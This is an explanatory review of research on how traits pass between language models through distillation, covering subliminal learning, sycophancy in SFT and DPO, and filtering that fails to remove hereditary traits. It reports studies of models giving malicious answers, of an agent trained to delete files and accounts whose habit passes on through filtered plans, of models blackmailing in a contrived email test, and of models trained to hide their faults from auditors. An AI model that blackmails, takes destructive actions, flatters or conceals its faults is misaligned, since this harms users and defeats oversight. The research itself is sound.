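Suppose a teacher picks the number 7 with probability 0.6 under the owl prompt and 0.5 under a neutral one, and otherwise picks 4. A list containing 7 has a gap of log (0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and one containing 4 has a gap of log (0.4/0.5), or −0.22. The average gap under the owl prompt is 0.6 × 0.18 − 0.4 × 0.22, or about 0.02, which is far smaller in magnitude than either gap but still positive.

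In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the gap for a single example only weakly predicted how that example moved the student, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. They also penalized the student for moving too far along the trait's direction. In Qwen, this reduced the average rate of naming owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the untrained model's 1.1%, and the rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4%. Accuracy on the number task hardly changed. The method can only protect against traits that someone specifies in advance.

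These two accounts are fairly compatible, since one describes a direction that the student learns and the other describes how it moves in that direction. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a more deflationary account in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at a middle LoRA rank, weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rank where the effect peaked depended on the trait, and with Qwen it was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles.

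The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". At rank 32, the chance of wolves appearing in its answers rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the system prompt from the test, the chance was only 12.9%. Turning off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" nearly eliminated the effect.

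LoRA can't be the whole explanation, however, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced subliminal learning in a small model, Pythia-160M, while training all of its weights. They also did it with plain gradient descent, though this required a much higher learning rate. Blank and colleagues had found that language models needed an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

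Both sides' measurements may be right for their own models and settings. LoRA made the effect much easier to produce in the larger instruct models, where Blank's and Nief's groups both failed to produce it by training all the weights. Tang and colleagues' result shows that LoRA isn't necessary in every model. Most home-made copies use LoRA, so they are trained under the conditions where the effect is strongest, but LoRA also makes the outcome sensitive to rank and system prompt.

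### From favourite animals to skills

Simple preferences are easy to produce with a prompt, so it wasn't clear whether a student could acquire something more complicated this way, such as a skill. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. After removing examples that mentioned counting or spelling, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining 11,000 answers.

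The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. Applying LoRA only to the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, raised the student's score to 59.8%. Its teacher scored 95.2%.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on a chatbot's transcripts, because it used everyday written answers, and fewer of them than the 16,050 conversations that Luca's author used. However, the student could already count letters to some extent, and the training may mainly have strengthened that ability.

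To test a skill that the model couldn't already have, Dubiński and colleagues created a small neural network with random weights and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained only on sampled text explained none, though it did learn to answer with four numbers as the task required.

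Transcripts contain only sampled text, so if this result holds more generally, they are much less likely to pass on an unfamiliar skill than one the student already partly has. More text can sometimes compensate. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on lists of numbers it generated. With the teacher's probabilities, about 90,000 lists were enough for students to answer in French on 23.5% of such prompts. With only sampled text, a student needed 4.5 million lists, far more than any personal log would hold, to reach 17.0% at one point in training, and the rate fell to 8.5% by the end.

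These results also suggest that a single steering vector can't explain everything that passes between related models, though it may explain a love of cats. When the researchers trained a vector directly on letter counting, it reached 48.8% accuracy, below the best student. The student also had 11.1% accuracy on letters that occurred 11 to 15 times, more than its teacher had seen in training, while the vector never got these right.

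### Do the teacher and student have to be related?

Blank and colleagues' theory predicts that transfer between model families should be weak because each model represents a concept in its own way. They tested this indirectly with Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo-3 7B. Adding a trait's vector to a model generally made it better at predicting number lists that the same model had written when prompted to have that trait. But adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists. This is evidence about the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't directly show that transfer fails, because they didn't train a student from one family on the other's data.

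Liu and colleagues trained students on lists from a different model, covering all six teacher-student pairings among Qwen, Llama and Gemma. For each student, they even selected the 10,000 lists, out of 40,000, that best matched the trait according to that student's own probabilities. Qwen students of a malicious Qwen teacher gave malicious answers 45.2% of the time, but Llama and Gemma students of the same teacher did so less than 0.5% of the time. For the owl trait, the rate was 29.3% when Gemma taught Gemma and at most 2.1% in any mixed pair. Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting data also made almost no difference to Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

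In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported the opposite. They used small base models whose training histories they could compare precisely, including Pythia models that differed in their random initial weights, set before pre-training, or in the order of their pre-training text. Two models that start with the same initial weights but are trained on the text in a different order have different weights by the time fine-tuning begins, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

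Tang and colleagues trained students with many combinations of settings. They counted a run as a success only if the student had a higher probability of naming the target animal than every control student. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded and the median gain in that probability among the successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
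| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pre-training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the 14% in the last row was far above chance, with 774 successes, while random relabelling of the students gave more than 229 successes only one time in twenty. Tang and colleagues therefore showed that a trait can pass between unrelated models, contrary to the original account of subliminal learning. But the effect was much smaller than within a single model, and the table's gains exclude failed runs.

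Two findings give reason to doubt that the same would happen with larger chatbots. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that had damaged the student's general command of language. Pythia's signal was also unusually simple. The researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that matched only how often it wrote each number. When the teacher and student were the same model, these lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments with larger instruct models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. An unrelated model may pick up number frequencies more easily than a more complex signal, but Tang and colleagues didn't establish that this was why the trait crossed between models.

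They got more consistent transfer by training students on the teacher's full probabilities, which worked in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But in one version of this test, with Pythia-160M as teacher and the larger Pythia-410M as student, removing animal names from the probabilities eliminated almost all of the effect. The student had mostly been learning from the probabilities of animal words that never appeared in the text. Someone who has only transcripts can't train on these probabilities.

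A trait that fails to pass from one model to another may still pass between a different pair, or between the same two models with their roles reversed. Some of the Pythia models passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly, and others did the reverse. Nobody has measured how well GPT-4o does either.

### A cross-family result in AI agents

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) claim to show transfer between larger models in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to delete files and accounts whenever it could, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest. They then tested the students on ambiguous problems, such as a suspicious file, that the students could handle by deleting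 something or by taking a milder step.

Llama students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit, since students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks also chose destruction in 16.4% of trials. Both teachers wrote very short plans, usually with a single action, so their students learned to commit immediately to an action, which was sometimes deletion.

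Dang and colleagues separated the two effects by letting students investigate before acting. In this version, students of the deletion-trained teacher chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of trials, compared with 4.9% for students of a control teacher that had learned the same tasks in the same format but with reversible actions. This is good evidence that, within Llama, the teacher's habit passed through the filtered plans.

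The evidence is much weaker for Qwen. Training on the Llama teacher's plans raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of destructive choices from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, a gain of 9.3 percentage points. The three training runs gave rates of 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one student became much less destructive than the untrained Qwen. Dang and colleagues trained no control student on Qwen, and in Llama the harmless random teacher had produced a larger gain of 15.2 points, so Qwen's whole increase could come from learning to act quickly. The test that allowed investigation included only Llama students.

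A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a Llama teacher to use the command "chmod" to change file permissions, even when other commands would do. Training Qwen on the teacher's plans for monitoring a computer, with any mention of chmod removed, raised its rate of choosing chmod first from 0% to 45%. A control in Llama produced no increase, but there was again no control in Qwen, and the test had only 20 tasks. Plans that named no permission command counted as not choosing chmod, so a student that had learned to name a command straight away could score higher without preferring chmod.

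Even a well-controlled increase in Qwen wouldn't necessarily be subliminal. The plans were ordinary English about managing files and accounts, and a student from another family could learn from their content in the usual way. The filter might also have created a signal, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the deletion-trained teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the students saw a different selection of tasks. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the habit, and their cross-family result doesn't show that Llama passed Qwen a hidden signal unrelated to the meaning of the text.

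### What this means for copies of GPT-4o

Gemma and Qwen have different base models from GPT-4o, so subliminal learning probably contributes little when a builder trains one of them on GPT-4o's transcripts. Without a control, the builder couldn't distinguish a small effect from other results of fine-tuning. If the copy shares an unexpected disposition with GPT-4o, the more likely cause is something in the meaning or style of the replies, which can transmit a trait even after someone removes its obvious examples.

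A student made from one of the 2024 versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI let customers fine-tune may share an ancestor with the versions that wrote people's ChatGPT transcripts. A student made from GPT-4.1 may too, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other through numbers. In the persona experiment with 50 conversations, the copy built on GPT-4o changed much more than the one built on Llama, as shared ancestry would predict. But those conversations displayed the persona openly, so the experiment can't show whether any of it passed subliminally.

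Few people can still make such a student. OpenAI had already stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers, and in July 2026 it also closed the service to organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A hobbyist who hadn't fine-tuned a model with OpenAI before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, or soon afterwards, can't start now. Anything the remaining customers make from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts both models down.

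Home-made copies can more easily share an ancestor with each other. If someone publishes a GPT-4o copy built on Gemma 4 31B, and another person trains Gemma 4 31B on its replies, the new student has the same ancestor as its teacher. Traits of the first copy, including accidental side effects of its training, could then pass through replies that don't show them. Lambent may have created a similar situation on a smaller scale by having Gemma write memories in Fable's voice and then training Gemma on them. The student could have picked up something of how Gemma played Fable, as well as what the memories said.

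A builder can test for this by training two students from the same Gemma model. One trains on the published copy's answers to ordinary questions, and the other on the original Gemma's answers to the same questions, with visible signs of the trait removed from both sets. If, in several runs with different random seeds, only the first student shows the trait, then the copy's answers passed it on without visibly showing it.

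## Does flattery transfer?

A copy can learn the flattery in GPT-4o's transcripts without any hidden channel, because SFT raises the probability of every compliment in the log, as it does for any other wording. The copy might also learn kinds of sycophancy that the log hardly shows, such as giving way when a user disputes a correct answer. Researchers have found that this tendency can grow while a model trains on ordinary-looking replies, and that how much it grows depends heavily on the training method.

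### Training on replies that flatter

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models with known faults so that others could practise finding them. The 14 faults included flattery and deference, which here means going along with users even when they are wrong. For each fault, the researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet to behave that way and recorded about 3,000 short conversations designed to bring it out. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations, then used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 14B on the replies.

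The researchers tested each model on 50 new scenarios, with a system prompt that didn't mention the fault. Every trained Llama showed its fault more strongly than the original Llama did, and the Qwen versions acquired the faults too. Claude has a different base model from both, so visible flattery can pass between model families even when subliminal signals probably wouldn't.

The 6,000 conversations may not be the only cause of the flattery. Before the tests, the researchers also trained the models not to admit their faults, and that stage included another 1,000 conversations showing the fault. The test scenarios came from much the same process as the training ones, so they don't show how far the flattery would spread to other subjects.

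Flattery was easier to notice than deference. An AI agent that investigated the models through ordinary chat reliably identified flattery, but it identified deference in only 17 of 64 attempts. When it could also read summaries of longer test conversations, it identified deference in 41 of 64. A user chatting with a copy of GPT-4o may likewise notice the compliments at once but miss that the model agrees when it shouldn't.

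### Measuring praise and agreement separately

A builder can't tell from a single sycophancy score why a copy is sycophantic. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that one model may be sycophantic because it seeks approval and another with the same score because it avoids conflict, and that the two may need different fixes.

The measure of excessive praise from Vennemeyer and colleagues, called SyPr, labels each sentence of a reply as praising the person, their effort or their result, or as not praising at all, and rates the strength of any praise from 0 to 1. The ratings add up to the observed praise, P. With W as the praise that the user's contribution and expected ability warrant, the excess for each type is

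X = max(0, P − W)

Suppose a reply to a correct sum contains 0.8 units of praise for the result. If a five-year-old's answer warrants 0.9 units and an engineer's warrants 0.3, the excess is 0 for the child and 0.5 for the engineer. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses for the three types.

SyPr ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 judging without the formula. The researchers found excessive praise in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. A copy built on a Qwen model of that size, like MirrorFlow's default student, may therefore flatter users often even before it is trained on any GPT-4o transcripts.

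Tests of agreement usually have the user object to a correct answer. Telling a model to be a flatterer evidently doesn't guarantee that it will give in. In one test, telling a model "You yield to social pressure" and directing it to change disputed answers raised the rate at which it gave in from 22.6% to 38.6%. Telling the same model that it was extremely sycophantic and always agreed with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points.

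### Agreement from replies that look neutral

That test comes from the August 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues followed sycophantic agreement through the training of OLMo-3-7B. The model's developer publishes its training data and a saved version from each stage, so outsiders can see where a behaviour appears.

The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 model versions answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." After SFT, OLMo switched to a wrong answer in about 12% of cases. The rate rose to 32% after preference optimisation with DPO and stayed about the same through a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

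The preference data contained about 260,000 pairs of replies. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models.

Very little in this data appeared to train the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, usually to ask for an update to something the model had missed. Another language model checked whether replies endorsed the user's views. When exactly one reply in a pair accepted a false premise, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time. The data clearly favoured correcting users, yet the model trained on it became more likely to abandon correct answers.

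Blank and colleagues then used SFT to train the SFT version of OLMo on the chosen replies alone. The rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase that DPO produced on the same data. Six other methods that contrast good replies with bad ones produced rates from 32.4% to 44.5%, at least as high as DPO's. The contrast between replies therefore matters, and the effect isn't specific to DPO's formula.

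The choice of teacher models mattered too. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic in its developer's DPO stage, which used replies from a mixture of models. Its rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues instead used Qwen3-32B's replies as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, the rate rose to 27.0%.

### How a student can give way more than its teachers

Qwen3-32B changed its own correct answers only 13.6% of the time, so OLMo ended up far more sycophantic than the model that wrote its chosen replies. The mathematics of DPO offers an explanation. The DPO loss compares the two replies in a pair by an implicit reward for each reply y:

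r(y) = β log [p_θ(y) / p_ref(y)]

Suppose one teacher, C, writes every chosen reply and another, R, writes every rejected one. A reply is good evidence of being "chosen" when C is much more likely than R to write it. The loss is therefore lowest when, apart from a constant, r(y) equals log [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]. Combining the two expressions gives the student that DPO aims for:

p_θ(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]^(1/β)

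The student starts from its own habits and moves in the direction that separates C from R. It doesn't stop automatically when it reaches C's level. If C rarely does something and R almost never does it, the ratio is still large.

Blank and colleagues approximated this ratio with the rates at which the two teachers gave way, s_C and s_R. Qwen3-32B's rate was 22.5 times Qwen3-0.6B's, so

ln (s_C / s_R) = ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1

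The student trained on these pairs gave way in 35% of cases according to the paper's main text, or 38.1% according to its appendix. When the labels were reversed, so that the smaller model's replies were chosen, the log-ratio became −3.1 and the student's rate fell to 0.6%. But that student also learned the smaller model's weaknesses. Its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it wrote rambling answers that exceeded the length limit.

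Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76). The table shows six of the 15, with figures from the appendix. All started at 12.5%.

| Chosen teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |
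| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |

The OLMo-2 rows support the theory well. OLMo-2-32B gave way in 27.1% of cases, but using its replies as the chosen ones didn't make the student worse, because the rejected teacher gave way even more often.

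The last two rows show the opposite of what transfer would predict. Qwen3-14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B, yet training the student to prefer Qwen3-14B's replies doubled the student's sycophancy rate, and training it to prefer Qwen3-4B's replies halved the rate. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must also have influenced the student.

The log-ratio also depends on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues tried six further challenges that named a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" Qwen3-32B, the chosen teacher in the main example, gave way to these in 54.0% of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected one, in 59.1%. That makes the log-ratio about −0.1 instead of 3.1. The researchers argue that the choice of challenges doesn't affect their results because the models stayed in mostly the same order, but the order of this pair reversed.

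Qwen3-0.6B's rate of 0.6% may therefore be weak evidence of firmness, since a very small model might simply repeat its answer unless the user supplies another. The contrast may have taught OLMo a larger model's readiness to reconsider, which leads to errors when the first answer was right. The experiments show that the choice of teachers and the contrast changed the student's behaviour, but not exactly which difference between the teachers it learned.

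### Sycophancy before preference training

In November 2026, Yang, Zehr and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about the same model in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each stage of training and found that sycophancy was mostly present by the end of SFT.

They used three published tests:

- **SycEval** asks mathematical and medical questions, then pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. The objections escalate from a simple denial to a claim of expertise, a false explanation and an invented academic citation. Some appear before the question instead of after the model's answer. The score is the share of correct answers that become wrong.
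- **The Perez test**, named after its first author, gives a short biography of a user who holds some opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. It then asks for the model's view. A model that paid no attention to the biography would side with the user about half the time.
- **ELEPHANT** covers requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It counts replies that validate the user's feelings, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's account of the situation without question.

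In all nine comparisons (three models on three tests), the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

ELEPHANT is the closest of the three to what people say about GPT-4o, but some of its measures changed much more than its average. On posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, OLMo's rate of emotional validation rose from 74.0% to 87.6% during preference training. People who answered the same posts validated the writer only 6.7% of the time. OLMo also avoided direct guidance more often (83.9%, up from 65.8%), but it accepted the writer's account less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%). Vennemeyer and colleagues deliberately left out emotional validation when they separated praise from agreement.

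Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The average activation was broadly similar for SFT data and preference data, but OLMo was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, so the researchers concluded that SFT exposed it to more sycophancy.

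This is weaker evidence than the behavioural tests. OLMo's highest-scoring dataset consisted of mathematical word problems about named people, which suggests that the direction picks up something besides sycophancy. Strengthening the direction in OLMo raised a judge's sycophancy rating by only 0.8 points out of 100, or 7.2 at a different layer. Counting examples also doesn't account for how training uses them. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, SFT and DPO used the same chosen replies, but DPO had the larger effect.

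An early origin wouldn't rule out transfer from a teacher, either. Many of the SFT examples came from commercial models that had already had preference training. An open model could pick up sycophancy by imitating those models during SFT, just as a copy of GPT-4o could from transcripts. Yang and colleagues say they can't test for this because the commercial developers don't publish how they trained their models.

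### Do the results for OLMo 3 conflict?

The two groups tested the same saved versions of OLMo, so their conclusions about where its sycophancy arises can both be right only if their tests measured different things. The clearest difference is that the user's objections in SycEval always named a wrong answer, while those behind the main results of Blank and colleagues didn't.

| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
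|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval, mathematics | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Perez test | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The first two rows come from the same study and the same questions. When the user said only that the answer was wrong, the SFT model gave way 40% as often as the DPO model. When the user named another option, the SFT model already gave way almost every time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. By Yang and colleagues' measure, the first row would mean that agreement mostly arises in preference training, and the second would mean that it was all there beforehand.

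The measurements are therefore compatible. After SFT, OLMo readily accepted an answer that a user supplied. Preference training made it much more likely to abandon its own answer when the user offered no alternative. Both studies also found that Tülu gave way less often after its developer's preference training.

Other factors besides naming an answer probably contribute to the difference. SycEval used free-form answers and questions of mixed difficulty, while Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model found easy. The SycEval results also varied by subject. DPO made OLMo worse on mathematics but slightly better on medicine.

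The broader claims still go further than the evidence. Blank and colleagues show that one kind of agreement can more than double during preference training, but not that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in general. Yang and colleagues show that high scores often appear earlier, but a test on which a model already scores 97.5% can't measure what later training adds. All these models are small, and neither study measured excessive praise.

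### Sycophancy through lists of numbers

The preference data consisted of ordinary replies. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) instead tested whether sycophancy could pass between models through random-looking numbers. This subliminal route works best when the models have the same starting weights.

The researchers fine-tuned one version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to correct users' false statements and another to agree with them. The agreeable version then generated lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any list containing numbers with strong associations, such as 666 or 911. They trained copies of the version that corrected users on between 100 and 8,000 of the remaining lists.

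At about 250 lists, the student's rate of sycophancy jumped by more than 50 percentage points to about 94%, and it stayed within about 10 points of that level as the number of lists increased. Vir and Bhatnagar call this a sharp threshold. They tested 100 lists and then 250, so the jump could have happened anywhere between those sizes, and the threshold applies only to this model and training set-up.

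The 94% is hard to interpret. Vir and Bhatnagar scored replies with a small model that compares the similarity of texts, and it may rate "Yes, the Earth is flat" and "No, the Earth isn't flat" as nearly the same because they share most of their words. Training on numbers also seems to have damaged the students in general, since reasoning scores fell by about 25% in all of them, including control students trained on lists from the original GPT-2.

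The researchers also defined their threshold relative to the original GPT-2 instead of the control students. The student had only recently learned to correct people, so training it on any lists of numbers might have weakened that behavior. To distinguish this effect from a signal in the agreeable teacher's numbers, they would need to directly compare sycophancy in students trained on the two kinds of lists.

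Even if the effect is real, Vir and Bhatnagar's teacher and student models both came from GPT-2, so the 250-example threshold may not hold for a copy of GPT-4o built on Gemma or Qwen.

### What a copy of GPT-4o would probably learn

Nobody is known to have run these tests on a copy of GPT-4o, so applying the results to one takes some inference. That inference is easier for praise. If GPT-4o's replies to a user are full of compliments, a student trained on them by SFT will probably learn to compliment people, as the models in *AuditBench* did. Their training used equal numbers of flattering and ordinary conversations, whereas a companion's log may have few ordinary ones from which the student could learn when to stop.

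Agreement is less certain to transfer. A companion's log may contain few factual disputes, so the SFT data would include few direct examples of how GPT-4o handled them. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, SFT on neutral replies still increased agreement, but the replies came from other teachers and the effect could differ for GPT-4o. The student may also give in easily before any training, as OLMo did when a user named a wrong answer. A builder who tests only the finished copy could easily attribute a habit to GPT-4o that Gemma already had.

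A builder who has only logs is limited to SFT, because logs contain no rejected replies. But if the builder follows Chen and colleagues' method and uses the student's own replies as the rejected ones, the resulting pairs have the kind of contrast that increased agreement most in OLMo.

In this set-up the rejected teacher, R, is the student itself, so p_R and p_ref are the same. If β is 1, the formula for the ideal student reduces to p_C, an exact match for GPT-4o. With a smaller β, the student overshoots. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4o gives way in 20% of disputes and the student in 10%, and that the pairs include such disputes. With β at 0.5, the relative weights of giving way and holding firm are

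0.10 × (0.20 / 0.10)² = 0.40 and 0.90 × (0.80 / 0.90)² ≈ 0.71

The ideal student would therefore give way in 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.71), or about 36% of disputes, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it would give way in over 99%. Actual training usually stops long before it reaches this ideal, but even a single round of DPO can in principle make a copy more sycophantic than the original.

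If the student gives in more often than GPT-4o did, the same method should instead make it firmer. A modern student may also be more capable than GPT-4o, and Blank and colleagues' experiments found that agreement fell when a weaker Qwen model's replies were preferred over a stronger one's. The builder can't use GPT-4o's reputation for flattery to predict the direction of the change, because that reputation is largely about praise and emotional validation.

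A builder could get a rough answer in advance by running both kinds of challenge on the student and on one of the GPT-4o versions still in the API, though those older versions may yield to challenges at different rates from the model in the user's logs. Both kinds are needed because Qwen3-32B looked far more sycophantic than Qwen3-0.6B on one kind and slightly less sycophantic on the other.

The amount of data also matters. When OLMo was trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs, its rate rose from 12.5% to only 14.3% after 10,000 pairs and 17.9% after 20,000, but reached 31.1% after 75,000. Luca's author had 16,050 conversations. These results suggest a modest effect if each conversation supplied one pair, and a much larger one if each supplied five, for a total of about 80,000. A hobbyist's training settings may also be more aggressive than OLMo's, so these numbers are only a guide.

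None of these studies tested whether excessive praise grows when the preference data looks neutral. Data built from GPT-4o's transcripts might not look neutral, because if the old replies open with compliments and the student's replies don't, each pair directly rewards the compliment. A copy trained this way could become more flattering without becoming more willing to accept a false claim, so the builder needs to run SyPr or a similar test of praise as well as challenging the copy's correct answers.

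## Why does deleting examples of a trait often fail to remove it?

Deleting the flattering replies from a log and training on the rest may not keep flattery out of the copy. When researchers tried this with other traits, the student often picked up the trait anyway. They call such traits hereditary because they pass from teacher to student in ordinary distillation, often even after a filter has removed every example it can find. Replacing a small set of replies with another model's has worked much better than deleting them, but the reasons are still unclear.

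### Three traits in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reported that versions of Gemini trained only with pre-training and SFT scored much like the released versions on a range of safety tests. SFT data therefore looked like a good place to remove unwanted behaviour. But in June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team described, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, how poorly filtering that data had worked. The team studied three traits:

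- **Negative emotion.** The researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the distress in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** They asked for summaries of 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted that it was really 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived test, the model acts as an email assistant and finds messages about an affair, which it can use as leverage to protect its goals.

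Each trait could have come from Gemini's base model, from the prompts in its SFT data or from the replies to them. To find out which, the team took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of OLMo 3, which doesn't show the traits, and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on several sets of replies to them. One set was OLMo's original replies, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the others. Since the base model and the prompts stayed the same, any difference between the trained models had to come from the replies.

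Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies were confused about the date and engaged in blackmail, while students trained on OLMo's original replies largely did neither. With a single teacher, a student's score broadly followed the teacher's, though students were less confused about the date than their teachers and more prone to blackmail.

The team then looked for the replies responsible. They selected prompts whose replies shared a feature, such as mentioning a date (734 of the 10,000) or involving roleplay (540). For each group, they trained students with different combinations of replies. The results below show date confusion for the date prompts and blackmail for the roleplay prompts.

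| Prompts in the group | All other prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's replies | OLMo's replies | The trait appears |
| OLMo's replies | Gemini's replies | The trait disappears |
| Deleted | Gemini's replies | The trait hardly changes |

Changing the source of the answers to 5 to 10% of the prompts was enough to add or remove either trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

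The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays along with fictional scenarios, so a student that learns to roleplay also learns to blackmail. If so, a filter for blackmail would have missed the roleplay examples that taught it. But roleplay isn't the only source, because almost every group of Gemini replies that the team added to OLMo's data raised the blackmail rate, including replies to 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused. Date confusion had a narrower source, and only the date prompts affected it more than their number would suggest.

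Students trained on OLMo's replies might also avoid blackmail because they fail to notice the opportunity. The team checked this by reading the students' reasoning. These students noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but when they did notice it, they were the least likely to use it, so lower ability doesn't explain the whole difference.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, and after that the source of the replies made little difference. The cause may be prompts found only in Gemini's SFT data, or frustrated replies to those prompts. Gemini's base model also contributed, since it showed more negative emotion than OLMo's after both were trained on the same OLMo data.

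This was an informal research update with one training run for each combination of replies, and the blackmail results were noisy. The contrast between replacing and deleting is more convincing because it has been reproduced.

### The same pattern in open models

In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The teacher and student came from different model families each time, and the teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the same kind of OLMo data.

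In the blackmail test, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which Luca's author and Lambent used as their student. It blackmailed in nearly every trial. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been trained for chat.

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Nemotron before training on Gemma's replies | 4.7% |
| Trained on all of Gemma's replies | 25.8% |
| Trained after deleting 844 roleplay prompts | 26.2% |
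| Trained with Qwen3.5-9B's answers to those 844 prompts | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 2.0% |

The 844 prompts were 4.2% of the data. The 25.8% figure combines three training runs that ranged from 21% to 31%, so the difference between 25.8% and 26.2% is too small to be meaningful. The fall to 8.7% is much larger than that variation, but the student still scored well above the model that supplied the new answers. Replacing the roleplay answers therefore removed most of the trait but not all of it.

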